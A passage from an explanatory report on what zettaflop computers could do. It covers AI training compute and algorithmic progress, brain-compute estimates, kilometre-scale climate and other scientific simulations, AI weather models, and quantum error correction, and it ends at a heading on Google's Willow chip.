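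Prices support the claim that computing is scarce. Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. But users as well as researchers contribute to the scarcity, so it doesn't show that companies most want larger training runs.

### How much comes from better algorithms

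Some of the best evidence against judging AI progress by the size of training runs comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models, and Sam McCandlish added details the same day. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and McCandlish, who also works there, both co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper. They disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when Anthropic released them.

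California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, so the disclosure matters to regulators. It also shows how little of Anthropic's computing capacity goes into a finished model. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. Working together at 40% utilisation, that many H100s would do 10^26 operations in a day and a half.

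Jared Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, provided AI keeps making research more productive. A year earlier, Epoch AI had projected from past trends that the largest training run of late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.7 × 10^28 operations, 170 times Kaplan's figure.

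The disclosure covers most of one company's models, so the strongest Claude models could be exceptions. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Other developers may still need larger runs.

Estimates of algorithmic progress support the same conclusion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, placed models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and compared their scores with the computing used to train them. It estimated that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, just under four years of algorithmic progress gives developers as much as the thousandfold step from an exaflop to a zettaflop.

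The sixfold figure could be far off. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some results by almost a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a cleaner measurement, though on a tiny model. Volunteers compete to train a language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as possible. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold speedup in about two years, or nearly sixfold a year. The close match with Ho's estimate may be luck, because the volunteers were tuning one task and can't have found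 the same gains that matter at a frontier laboratory.

OpenAI's loss curve shows how hard it is to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more computing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the curve for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Steady growth in computing can't explain the change, because under a scaling law it would make the yearly drops smaller.

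OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI may have been catching up rather than permanently changing its pace. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research and caught up on computing all at once.

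Rough arithmetic fits both that account and a purely algorithmic one. If the 2020 scaling law holds for OpenAI's code, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times as much computing, or algorithms 30 times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing grew 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. Algorithms that improved sixfold each year would become 36 times as efficient over two years. Without knowing how many operations were used to train each model, we can't tell from the curve which contributed more.

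The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, although thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR's analysis found no comparable acceleration in capability scores, according to 机器之心.

### Experiments also need computing

Finding better algorithms takes computing power, because researchers have to train models and compare the results, and most attempts fail. Two of the most active NanoGPT contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Jared Kaplan, who argues that algorithms have dominated recent progress, still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic uses it to train models, run experiments and generate data.

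A zettaflop computer would let researchers test ideas much faster. An experiment of 10^24 operations, one percent of a 10^26-operation training run, would take 42 minutes at 40% utilisation. In 100 days the computer could do about 3,500 of these experiments, or a single training run of 3.5 × 10^27 operations. The experiments may well be the better use of the time if they lead to an improvement that halves the computation needed for every later model.

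Small experiments can mislead, however. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help little or even do harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones. In one made-up example, a method saves about 10% at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer with only a small computer would probably discard it. At 40% utilisation, a 10^25-operation test takes about seven hours on a zettaflop computer and ten months on an exaflop one.

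No one knows how much algorithmic progress would slow if computing stopped growing. METR studied research at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the investigators saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks. AI systems that do research use computing for inference, so replacing human work with AI work increases the need for chips.

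The argument for more computing is therefore stronger for a company's whole fleet than for any one training run. A zettaflop computer is probably most useful to a leading developer for running thousands of experiments, generating practice for reinforcement learning and serving a very large number of copies of its models. Several separate clusters can do those jobs, so the problem of making all the chips work as one computer matters less than it does for Linpack.

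### Comparing computers with brains

An older way of predicting what faster computers would do for AI was to estimate the speed of the human brain and work out when a computer would match it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, which detects edges and movement in about ten million patches of an image per second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so Moravec scaled up by weight and estimated that matching the brain would take roughly 10^14 instructions a second. He forecast that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

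Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used similar comparisons in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to estimate 10^16 calculations a second. He expected a computer of that speed to cost $1,000 around 2020 and AI to reach human level in 2029.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to simulate a particular brain, which could be far more than a different program would need to do the same tasks. The estimate depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Simulating only the firing of neurons takes about 10^18 FLOP/s, while including the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches takes 10^22 FLOP/s. If every molecule matters, the simulation takes about 10^43 FLOP/s.

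The most careful estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of its methods counts the signals crossing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse carries between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method calculates an upper limit from the brain's power use of about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, that much power can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature.

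Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than a zettaflop (10^21 FLOP/s) at under 10%. The table shows how many brains a zettaflop computer would match on each estimate, counting each instruction or calculation as one FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains matched by a zettaflop |
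|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 10 million |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | 1 million |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, firing of neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, electrical detail | 10^22 | 0.1 |

On the assumptions used earlier, a zettaflop computer can also run about a million copies of a trillion-parameter model. The match with Carlsmith's million brains is a coincidence, because a different model size or writing speed would give a different number of copies. The calculation doesn't show that one copy can do one person's work.

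The comparison suggests that a zettaflop computer would probably be fast enough to run a human-level AI if somebody had the program, but it can't show that anyone will have it. Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in double precision in 2008, and nobody could make it do a person's job. A single H100 reaches about the same speed at 16-bit precision. Only the software that runs on the H100 has changed since it went on sale.

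A FLOP/s figure also doesn't measure memory or communication. The brain, unlike a chip, stores much of its memory in the same connections that do its computing, so two systems with equal arithmetic speed could do very different amounts of useful work.

### From running a brain to training one

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate how much computing it might take to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution's.

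One of Cotra's anchors is the computation a human brain does during childhood and youth. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A zettaflop computer at 40% utilisation would do that many in 42 minutes, and Meta used 38 times as many to train Llama 3. At the other extreme, training might require as much computation as evolution did, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations. That would take the zettaflop computer nearly 8 trillion years.

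The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Cotra gave the most weight to estimates in between, based on how large a neural network would have to be to match the brain and how much training such a network would need. The median date was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra revised it to about 2040.

These forecasts have had mixed results on hardware. Moravec was right that consumer machines would reach 10^14 operations a second in the 2020s, at least in low precision. Kurzweil was too optimistic about price. Reaching 10^16 FLOP/s at 8 bits in 2023 took five H100s, which cost about $150,000 instead of the $1,000 he forecast. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 2019 as the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s, but that speed still cost about $15 million in 2023, even at 8 bits.

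The forecasts of human-level AI are harder to judge. Kurzweil's date of 2029 hasn't arrived, and AI has developed very unevenly compared with people. Models that produce groundbreaking mathematics still make elementary mistakes. Moravec correctly predicted the decade in which AI became widely useful. That may be more than luck, since cheap computing let researchers try methods that had been too expensive. But it doesn't confirm the estimate of the brain's computing power, because computers were improving so fast that a figure ten times higher or lower would have moved the date by only a few years.

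Cotra's forecast of 2050 now looks too late, largely because she assumed slower progress in algorithms than Ho has since estimated. In 2020 Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed roughly every two to three years. Ho estimates a halving about every five months, or roughly a sixfold gain each year. Suppose a task would have taken 10^30 operations to learn with the methods of 2020. After six years of halving every two and a half years, it would take 1.9 × 10^29, which is 15 years' work for a zettaflop computer at 40% utilisation. After six years of sixfold yearly gains, it would take 2.1 × 10^25, or 15 hours. Ho's team measured progress on abilities that models already had, and nobody knows whether the same rate applies to abilities that no model has yet reached.

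## What zettaflop computers do for scientific simulation

A computer a thousand times faster can run a weather simulation on a grid only about ten times finer. Simulations in other fields have similar limits.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells. It calculates how air, heat and water move between neighbouring cells over a short time step, then repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number in both horizontal directions. It also halves the time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves travel too many cells in one step. The amount of computation therefore rises 8 times (2 × 2 × 2), or 16 times if the cells also become half as tall. A computer a thousand times faster can run the same forecast in the same time with cells a tenth as wide, since 10^3 is 1,000. If the height of the cells shrinks in proportion,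 both dimensions can be only 5.6 times smaller, since 5.6^4 is about 1,000.

The history of NICAM, a Japanese global model, roughly fits these rules. *A global LES simulation* (Matsugishi, 2023) gives NICAM's finest grid as 3.5 kilometres in 2007, on a 40-teraflop computer, and 0.22 kilometres in 2023, on a 488-petaflop computer. The later computer was 12,200 times faster, and its grid was 16 times finer. Under the rules, that increase in speed should make the grid 23 times finer without extra vertical detail, or 10.5 times finer with it.

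### Kilometre-scale climate runs

Most global climate models have cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Thunderstorms are much smaller, so these models use formulas to estimate the average effect of all the storms in a cell. *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026) explains that a model with cells under about 5 kilometres wide can simulate much of the rising and sinking air directly. Smaller cells also show mountains and coasts in more detail. *Scientists eye hurricanes, rainfall in global high-def* (Hosansky, 2025) describes simulations of Typhoon Ragasa in which a 3.75-kilometre grid showed extreme rain on Taiwan's windward slopes and almost none behind them, while a 15-kilometre grid blurred the wet and dry areas together.

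The table lists recent global runs. The ICON figures come from *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025), and the SD3 figures come from *SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Computer | Cell width (km) | Simulated days per day | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM, 2023 | Frontier, 32,768 GPUs | 3.25 | 458 | atmosphere, land |
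| ICON, 2025 | JUPITER, 20,480 chips | 1.25 | 146 | atmosphere, land, ocean, carbon cycle |
| SD3, 2026 | CNIS (China), 24,576 GPUs | 1.5 | 206 | atmosphere, land, simplified ocean |
| ARP-GEM2, 2026 | European weather centre, 110 nodes | 2.6 | 200 | atmosphere, land |
| NICAM, 2026 | Fugaku, 81,920 nodes | 0.22 | – | atmosphere, for 8 hours |

JUPITER, in Germany, scores 1.000 exaflop on Linpack, so a double-precision zettaflop computer would be a thousand times as fast. By the rules above, it could run ICON at the same pace with 125-metre cells, or with 220-metre cells if the vertical detail increased too. Either grid should show much of the inside of a thunderstorm, which takes cells of around 200 metres (Owen, *How Fine Can Global Storm Models Get?*, 2026). Typhoon forecasts could also improve, because eddies only a few hundred metres wide are active when a typhoon strengthens rapidly.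 JST's *Rapid intensification of a typhoon reproduced by "Fugaku"* (2026) describes a simulation that followed a single typhoon for about four days at 100-metre resolution.

Most shallow clouds would still be too small for a zettaflop computer to resolve. They matter for climate because low clouds over the oceans reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Liang and colleagues say that simulating them requires a grid of 10 to 100 metres. Refining the grid from 1.25 kilometres to 100 metres would take about 2,000 times as much computing, and refining it to 10 metres about two million times as much. Running the 10-metre grid at ICON's present pace would require a computer of about 2,000 zettaflops.

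A finer grid improves some parts of a simulation but not others. Kilometre-scale models tend to produce "popcorn" rain, small intense bursts that don't occur in reality, and these largely disappeared in NICAM's 220-metre run. But the low clouds off California and Namibia also almost vanished, according to 24tv.ua's *Суперкомп'ютер уперше змоделював усю атмосферу Землі з рекордною точністю*. Muser Press' *220-meter global atmospheric model improves rainfall simulations* (2026) reports that the clouds also depended on the choice of turbulence formula. CMIP (2026), the project that compares the world's climate models, similarly found that high-resolution modelling in general has produced real advances, but not in every area.

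Better software can speed up a simulation as much as a faster computer can. ARP-GEM2 simulated 124 years at 2.6 kilometres using about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service. It ran on 110 nodes with a combined double-precision peak of about half a petaflop, while the GPUs that ran SD3 have a peak of about 800 petaflops. Both models simulate about 200 days of climate per day of computing, and SD3's finer grid explains only about a factor of five of the difference in computing power. ARP-GEM2 saves work partly by assuming that pressure and gravity balance vertically, which allows it to take long time steps. Liang and colleagues consider that assumption invalid for grid cells under 4 kilometres, because it misses the sudden vertical accelerations in storms. Even so, ARP-GEM2 has smaller errors in average climate than most standard models.

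### Why more processors help less and less

The 125-metre estimate assumes that a thousand times as many chips would run the whole simulation a thousand times faster, but the time steps limit the speedup. Making the cells a tenth as wide creates a hundred times as many cells, which a hundred times as many chips can share. It also requires ten times as many time steps, which have to run one after another because each starts from the result of the last. With a hundred times as many chips, ICON would simulate only about 15 days of climate per day of computing at 125 metres, so a 30-year simulation would take about two years.

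To restore the original pace, ten times as many chips would have to run every step ten times faster. ICON ran only 4.5 times faster when Klocke's team went from 2,048 chips to 20,480, and SD3 ran 3.1 times faster on eight times as many GPUs. As each chip's share of the work shrinks, communication between chips takes up more of the run time. ICON's speed levels off at about 10,800 columns of air per chip, and a 125-metre run on a thousand times as many chips would leave each chip with about 1,600.

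Amdahl's law describes the general limit on how much faster a program can run on more processors. If a fraction s of the work can't be split up, p processors run the program 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p) times as fast as one processor. When s is 0.01%, a million processors give a speedup of about 9,900, and adding more can't raise it above 10,000.

Small problems that need long simulated times gain the least. At each step, a molecular dynamics simulation calculates the forces on every atom in a protein or a piece of metal and moves the atoms forward by about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^-15 seconds). Simulating one microsecond therefore takes 500 million successive steps. In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System*, Santos, Moore and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 800,000 metal atoms on one Cerebras chip the size of a dinner plate, with one core for each atom. The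 chip ran more than 270,000 steps a second, 179 times as many as Frontier.

At Frontier's rate of about 1,500 steps a second, simulating a microsecond takes nearly four days, compared with half an hour on the Cerebras chip. A zettaflop computer with a thousand times as many of the same chips as Frontier would still take about four days. It could simulate a much bigger piece of metal in that time, but not a longer period.

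A zettaflop computer could also run a thousand separate simulations at once. This suits climate science because researchers need many runs to tune their models and to separate climate change from chance variation. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes the computing power needed for such large sets of runs as a basic limit on storm-resolving models. A zettaflop computer could run a thousand copies of ICON at 1.25 kilometres, each with slightly different settings and each as fast as the single run on JUPITER. For many climate questions, that may be a better use of the machine than one run at 125 metres.

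### Why many codes use little of the peak speed

LineShine's HPCG score is 1% of its Linpack score. HPCG solves equations in which each grid point depends only on its immediate neighbours, so memory limits its speed much more than arithmetic does. The scores in the table are from IT-Online.

| Computer | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
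| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but almost three-quarters of its HPCG speed, because Fugaku's processors have unusually fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed. A machine that reached a zettaflop on Linpack and 1% of that on HPCG would run memory-limited programs at about 10 exaflops.

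Memory bandwidth therefore predicts a climate model's speed better than FLOP/s does. Klocke and colleagues describe ICON as limited by bandwidth, and its central routines use about half of the chips' available bandwidth. A thousandfold increase in bandwidth could come well before a Linpack zettaflop. Each of JUPITER's 23,536 chips can fetch about 4 terabytes a second, and each Rubin can fetch 22, so about 4.3 million Rubins would have a thousand times JUPITER's bandwidth. A native double-precision zettaflop would need 30 million.

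Some scientific programs run at more than half of peak speed. The team that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing studied FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. Its program sustained 1.456 exaflops in double precision on LineShine, 58.9% of peak, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026). Chemistry programs of this kind can do most of their calculations as matrix multiplication, so they would be among the best candidates for emulated double precision.

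### Fusion and materials

Fusion researchers want to know how quickly heat leaks out of a plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in a reactor. Turbulence carries much of that heat. In a deuterium plasma, the swirls associated with electrons are about 60 times smaller and faster than those associated with atomic nuclei. Simulating both requires a grid 60 times finer in two directions and 60 times as many time steps as simulating the larger swirls alone, which multiplies the computation by up to 60^3, or 216,000.

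*Multi-scale gyrokinetic simulation of tokamak plasmas* (Howard, Holland and colleagues, 2016) simulated both sizes of turbulence together, but only in a small region of plasma. Comparison with measurements suggested that the two interact strongly, so simulating them separately can give the wrong heat loss. One simulation took 37 days on 17,000 processor cores, or 15 million processor-hours (MIT News, *New finding may explain heat loss in fusion reactors*, 2016).

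At their peak speed, those cores could have done about 10^21 operations in 37 days, which a zettaflop computer could do in one second. The same simulation on a zettaflop computer would take far longer than a second because its steps are sequential. But the computer could simulate thousands of regions and operating conditions at the same time, which a reactor designer needs more than a faster answer for one region.

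Faster computers increase the size of materials simulations less, because the work in the usual quantum method, density functional theory, grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Das, Kanungo and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Materials Modeling at Quantum Accuracy*, used 8,000 of Frontier's nodes to model 619,124 electrons, sustaining 660 petaflops. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about 6 million electrons, enough for a block of material only 2.2 times as long on each side. Chemists often use coupled-cluster theory, a more accurate method, as a reference. The work in its standard version grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so a thousandfold speedup allows a molecule only 2.7 times as large. Quantum computers may eventually scale better on some of these problems.

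### AI models in place of simulation

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It then predicts 6 or 12 hours ahead in a single step, while a physical model takes hundreds of short steps. Dongarra and colleagues report that AI models produce ten-day forecasts in seconds instead of hours.

Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first AI model to beat the leading physical ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions run by ECMWF, the European weather centre, on almost every measure. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and forecast length, according to *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024). It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one AI chip, while the physical ensemble takes hours on a supercomputer.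 Its successor, WeatherNext 2, takes less than a minute and is more accurate than GenCast on 99.9% of variables and forecast lengths, according to Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025).

AI weather models probably reduce arithmetic by less than they reduce running time. Kaplan, the HPE engineer, estimates that simulating six hours of global weather at 30 kilometres takes 8 trillion to 80 trillion double-precision operations, compared with 1.5 billion low-precision ones for an AI model called FourCastNet. The FourCastNet figure looks about a thousand times too low, because the model divides the globe into 16,200 patches and applies about 60 million parameters to each, which takes roughly 2 trillion operations. By that count, it does 4 to 40 times less arithmetic than the simulation. Much of the remaining speedup would come from doing low-precision matrix multiplication, which suits AI chips, instead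 of waiting for data from memory.

AI models are least reliable on weather unlike anything in their training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without any cyclones of category 3 or above. The retrained model predicted weaker storms when it should have forecast category 5 ones. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some strong storms there, so it had applied what it learned from those in other basins.

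*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that ECMWF's physical model also had smaller errors than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on real cases of record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Dongarra and colleagues add that AI models can't predict tornadoes, while fine-grained simulations can. Coarse resolution is part of the reason, since GenCast's cells are about 28 kilometres wide and a tornado is usually well under a kilometre across.

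These failures matter more for climate projections than for tomorrow's forecast, because a warmer climate will produce conditions that nobody has observed. AI models also still depend on physical models. GenCast learned from a 40-year reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physical model to observations.

Combining AI with physical simulation is already useful. The company behind SD3 uses machine learning to weight a mixture of AI forecasts and 12-kilometre simulations, which then guides its physical model. Over 730 forecasts, the 12-kilometre version predicted large-scale pressure patterns up to ten days ahead more accurately than the physical models of ECMWF and the American weather service. Kaplan describes another approach, in which an AI model supplies the effect of small eddies to a coarse simulation, making it at least ten times faster. When conditions move outside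 the training data, the developers retrain the model on new examples from small high-resolution simulations. A zettaflop computer could produce such examples for the whole planet with short simulations at a resolution of 100 to 200 metres. Simulating decades at that resolution would take too much computing time.

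## What counts as a large-scale quantum computer

Quantum computers with similar numbers of qubits can have very different error rates. Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits, and Quantinuum's Helios computer has 98. The best protected qubit on Willow had 772 errors per million rounds of error checking, while the best one on Helios had about five, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

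The number of physical qubits is a poor measure of scale because it doesn't reflect how often they fail. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of error, a program of 10,000 operations will have about ten errors, and any one of them can spoil the answer. More qubits of the same quality don't help, because a larger program has more chances to fail.

A quantum computer's scale depends on how many logical (error-protected) qubits it has, and on their error rate and speed. At an error rate of 10^-10 per logical operation, a computer can do about ten billion operations, on average, before an error occurs. Leaving a qubit idle also counts as an operation, because idle qubits decay too.

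"Large-scale" has no agreed cutoff. Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Many applications need error rates below 10^-10, according to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024). A reasonable minimum is therefore 100 logical qubits that can run any quantum program at that error rate, fast enough to finish within months. No existing machine is close to this minimum. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) call error rates of 10^-6 to 10^-8 "early" fault tolerance and say a computer in this range would still be valuable for some scientific calculations.

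### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong 0.03% of the time. A quantum computer can't do this directly, because nothing can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. But it can spread one logical qubit over several physical ones and measure only whether they match.

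Suppose three qubits store a logical 0 as 000 and a logical 1 as 111. One check tests whether the first two qubits match, and another tests whether the last two match. If the first qubit flips, the two strings become 100 and 011. In both, the first two qubits differ and the last two match, so the checks locate the error without revealing whether the logical qubit is 0 or 1, which preserves its amplitudes.

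Qubits can also suffer phase errors, which flip the sign of an amplitude and so ruin the interference that quantum algorithms depend on. Full error-correcting codes therefore have a second set of checks for these. Partial errors need no extra checks, because measuring a check turns a partial flip into either a complete flip or none.

A computer repeats the checks throughout a calculation. Each cycle has four steps:

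1. Gates connect each check qubit to a small group of data qubits, which hold the protected information.
2. The computer measures the check qubits and resets them, leaving the data qubits unmeasured.
3. An ordinary computer running a program called a decoder compares the results with those of earlier cycles. A changed result means that a data qubit or the check itself has failed.
4. The decoder works out the most likely set of errors, and the software takes them into account when it interprets later measurements.

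If the decoder picks the wrong set of errors, its correction can combine with the real errors to flip the logical qubit. The checks then look normal, so the computer cannot detect this logical error.

The decoder also has to keep up with the chip, which on Willow completes a cycle every 1.1 microseconds. If the decoder falls behind, the backlog can make the calculation exponentially slower. On a similar chip with 72 qubits, Google's team decoded up to a million cycles in real time, with an average delay of 63 microseconds. The logical error rate was 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% when a slower but more accurate decoder processed the data afterwards. Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* (2026) describes real-time decoding for Helios on Nvidia chips.

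### The threshold and code distance

Error correction adds qubits and gates that can themselves fail, so it helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, below which larger codes remove errors faster than they add them. For the surface code, the most widely studied design, simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (Stephens, 2013) put the threshold between 0.50% and 1.14% per gate, depending on the assumptions. More recent simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) put it at 0.7 to 0.8%.

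The amount of protection depends on the code distance, d, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can turn one valid logical state into another without any check noticing. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so a logical error takes at least four. In general it takes (d + 1)/2 errors for odd d, which leads to an approximate formula:

logical error rate ≈ A × (p / threshold)^((d + 1)/2)

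Here p is the physical error rate and A is a constant that depends on the code and the hardware. Raising the distance by two multiplies the logical error rate by p / threshold. The error suppression factor is the inverse, threshold / p.

With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.5%, the suppression factor is 2. Going from distance 7 to distance 21 takes seven steps of two, so it cuts the logical error rate by a factor of 2^7, or 128. With a physical error rate of 0.1%, the suppression factor is 10, and the same seven steps cut the logical error rate by a factor of ten million. *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* (Bluvstein, Evered and colleagues, 2023) points out that halving the physical error rate cuts the logical error rate of a distance-7 code by a factor of 16.

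The formula assumes that errors are mostly independent. A burst that hits many neighbouring qubits at once can defeat even a large code.

### Surface, colour and high-rate codes

The surface code arranges data qubits in a square grid with check qubits between them. Each check qubit interacts with at most four neighbouring data qubits, so a chip needs only short, fixed connections. A surface code of distance d uses d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits to encode one logical qubit.

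The colour code uses a honeycomb pattern in which each check covers four or six data qubits. It needs fewer data qubits than the surface code, (3d² + 1)/4 at distance d, and makes many logical gates easier. But its bigger checks take more gates, so errors have more chances to occur. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) reports an error rate of 0.82% per cycle for a distance-5 colour code on Willow. That is about three times the rate of the distance-5 surface code on the 72-qubit chip.

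High-rate codes store several logical qubits in one block. Most are quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few qubits no matter how large the block is. The qubits in a check may be far apart, so the hardware needs long-distance connections. IBM's "gross" code, for example, stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits and 144 check qubits, and each qubit connects to six others, some of them far away. Quantinuum's C4-Helix code stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. Surface codes with a similar code distance would need about 3.5 times as many.

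| Code | Distance | Data qubits per logical qubit | All qubits per logical qubit | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 7 | 49 | 97 | neighbours on a grid |
| Colour | 7 | 37 | 73 | neighbours, in groups of up to six |
| C4-Helix | 6 | 10 | – | long-distance |
| IBM's gross code | 12 | 12 | 24 | six per qubit, some long-distance |

At distance 12, a surface code would need 287 physical qubits per logical qubit, 12 times as many as the gross code. Whether a machine can use the gross code depends on its hardware. Helios stores its qubits in electrically charged barium atoms and moves them around, so any two can interact. Neutral-atom machines can also move their qubits. A superconducting chip has fixed qubits, so it would need long wires that cross one another to run the gross code.

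### Why some gates need magic states

Besides storing logical qubits safely, the computer has to perform gates on them without spreading errors through the code. This is fairly easy for Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard gate and the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1. In the colour code, the computer can perform a logical Clifford gate by applying simple gates to each physical qubit, or to matching pairs from two blocks, so one faulty gate damages at most one qubit per block.

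A quantum computer limited to Clifford gates has no advantage, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. Running every quantum program requires at least one other gate, usually the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude of the 1 state by e^(iπ/4). No error-correcting code can perform a complete set of gates using only the simple qubit-by-qubit method.

The standard solution is to prepare a separate logical qubit, called a magic state, in which the amplitude of 1 is ω times that of 0. The computer then applies a controlled-NOT between the data qubit and the magic state, and measures the magic state. If the result is 0, the data qubit has gone through a T gate. If the result is 1, the amplitude of 0 has been multiplied by ω instead, and the computer corrects this with a Clifford gate that multiplies the amplitude of 1 by ω². The two amplitudes are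 then ω and ω² times their original values, which is equivalent to 1 and ω because a factor shared by both has no effect on any measurement.

Each T gate uses up one magic state. The decoder also has to work in real time, because the choice of the next gate depends on the corrected measurement result.

Making good magic states takes extra qubits and time. One method, distillation, combines 15 imperfect states into one better state. If each has a small error rate p, the result has an error rate of about 35p³, so a 0.1% error rate falls to 3.5 × 10^-8. Another method, cultivation, grows a magic state in a small code and discards it if the checks find a problem. Google's team published a demonstration of cultivation on Willow in October 2026, and Quantinuum demonstrated high-fidelity magic states in 2025 by switching between codes.

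### Willow

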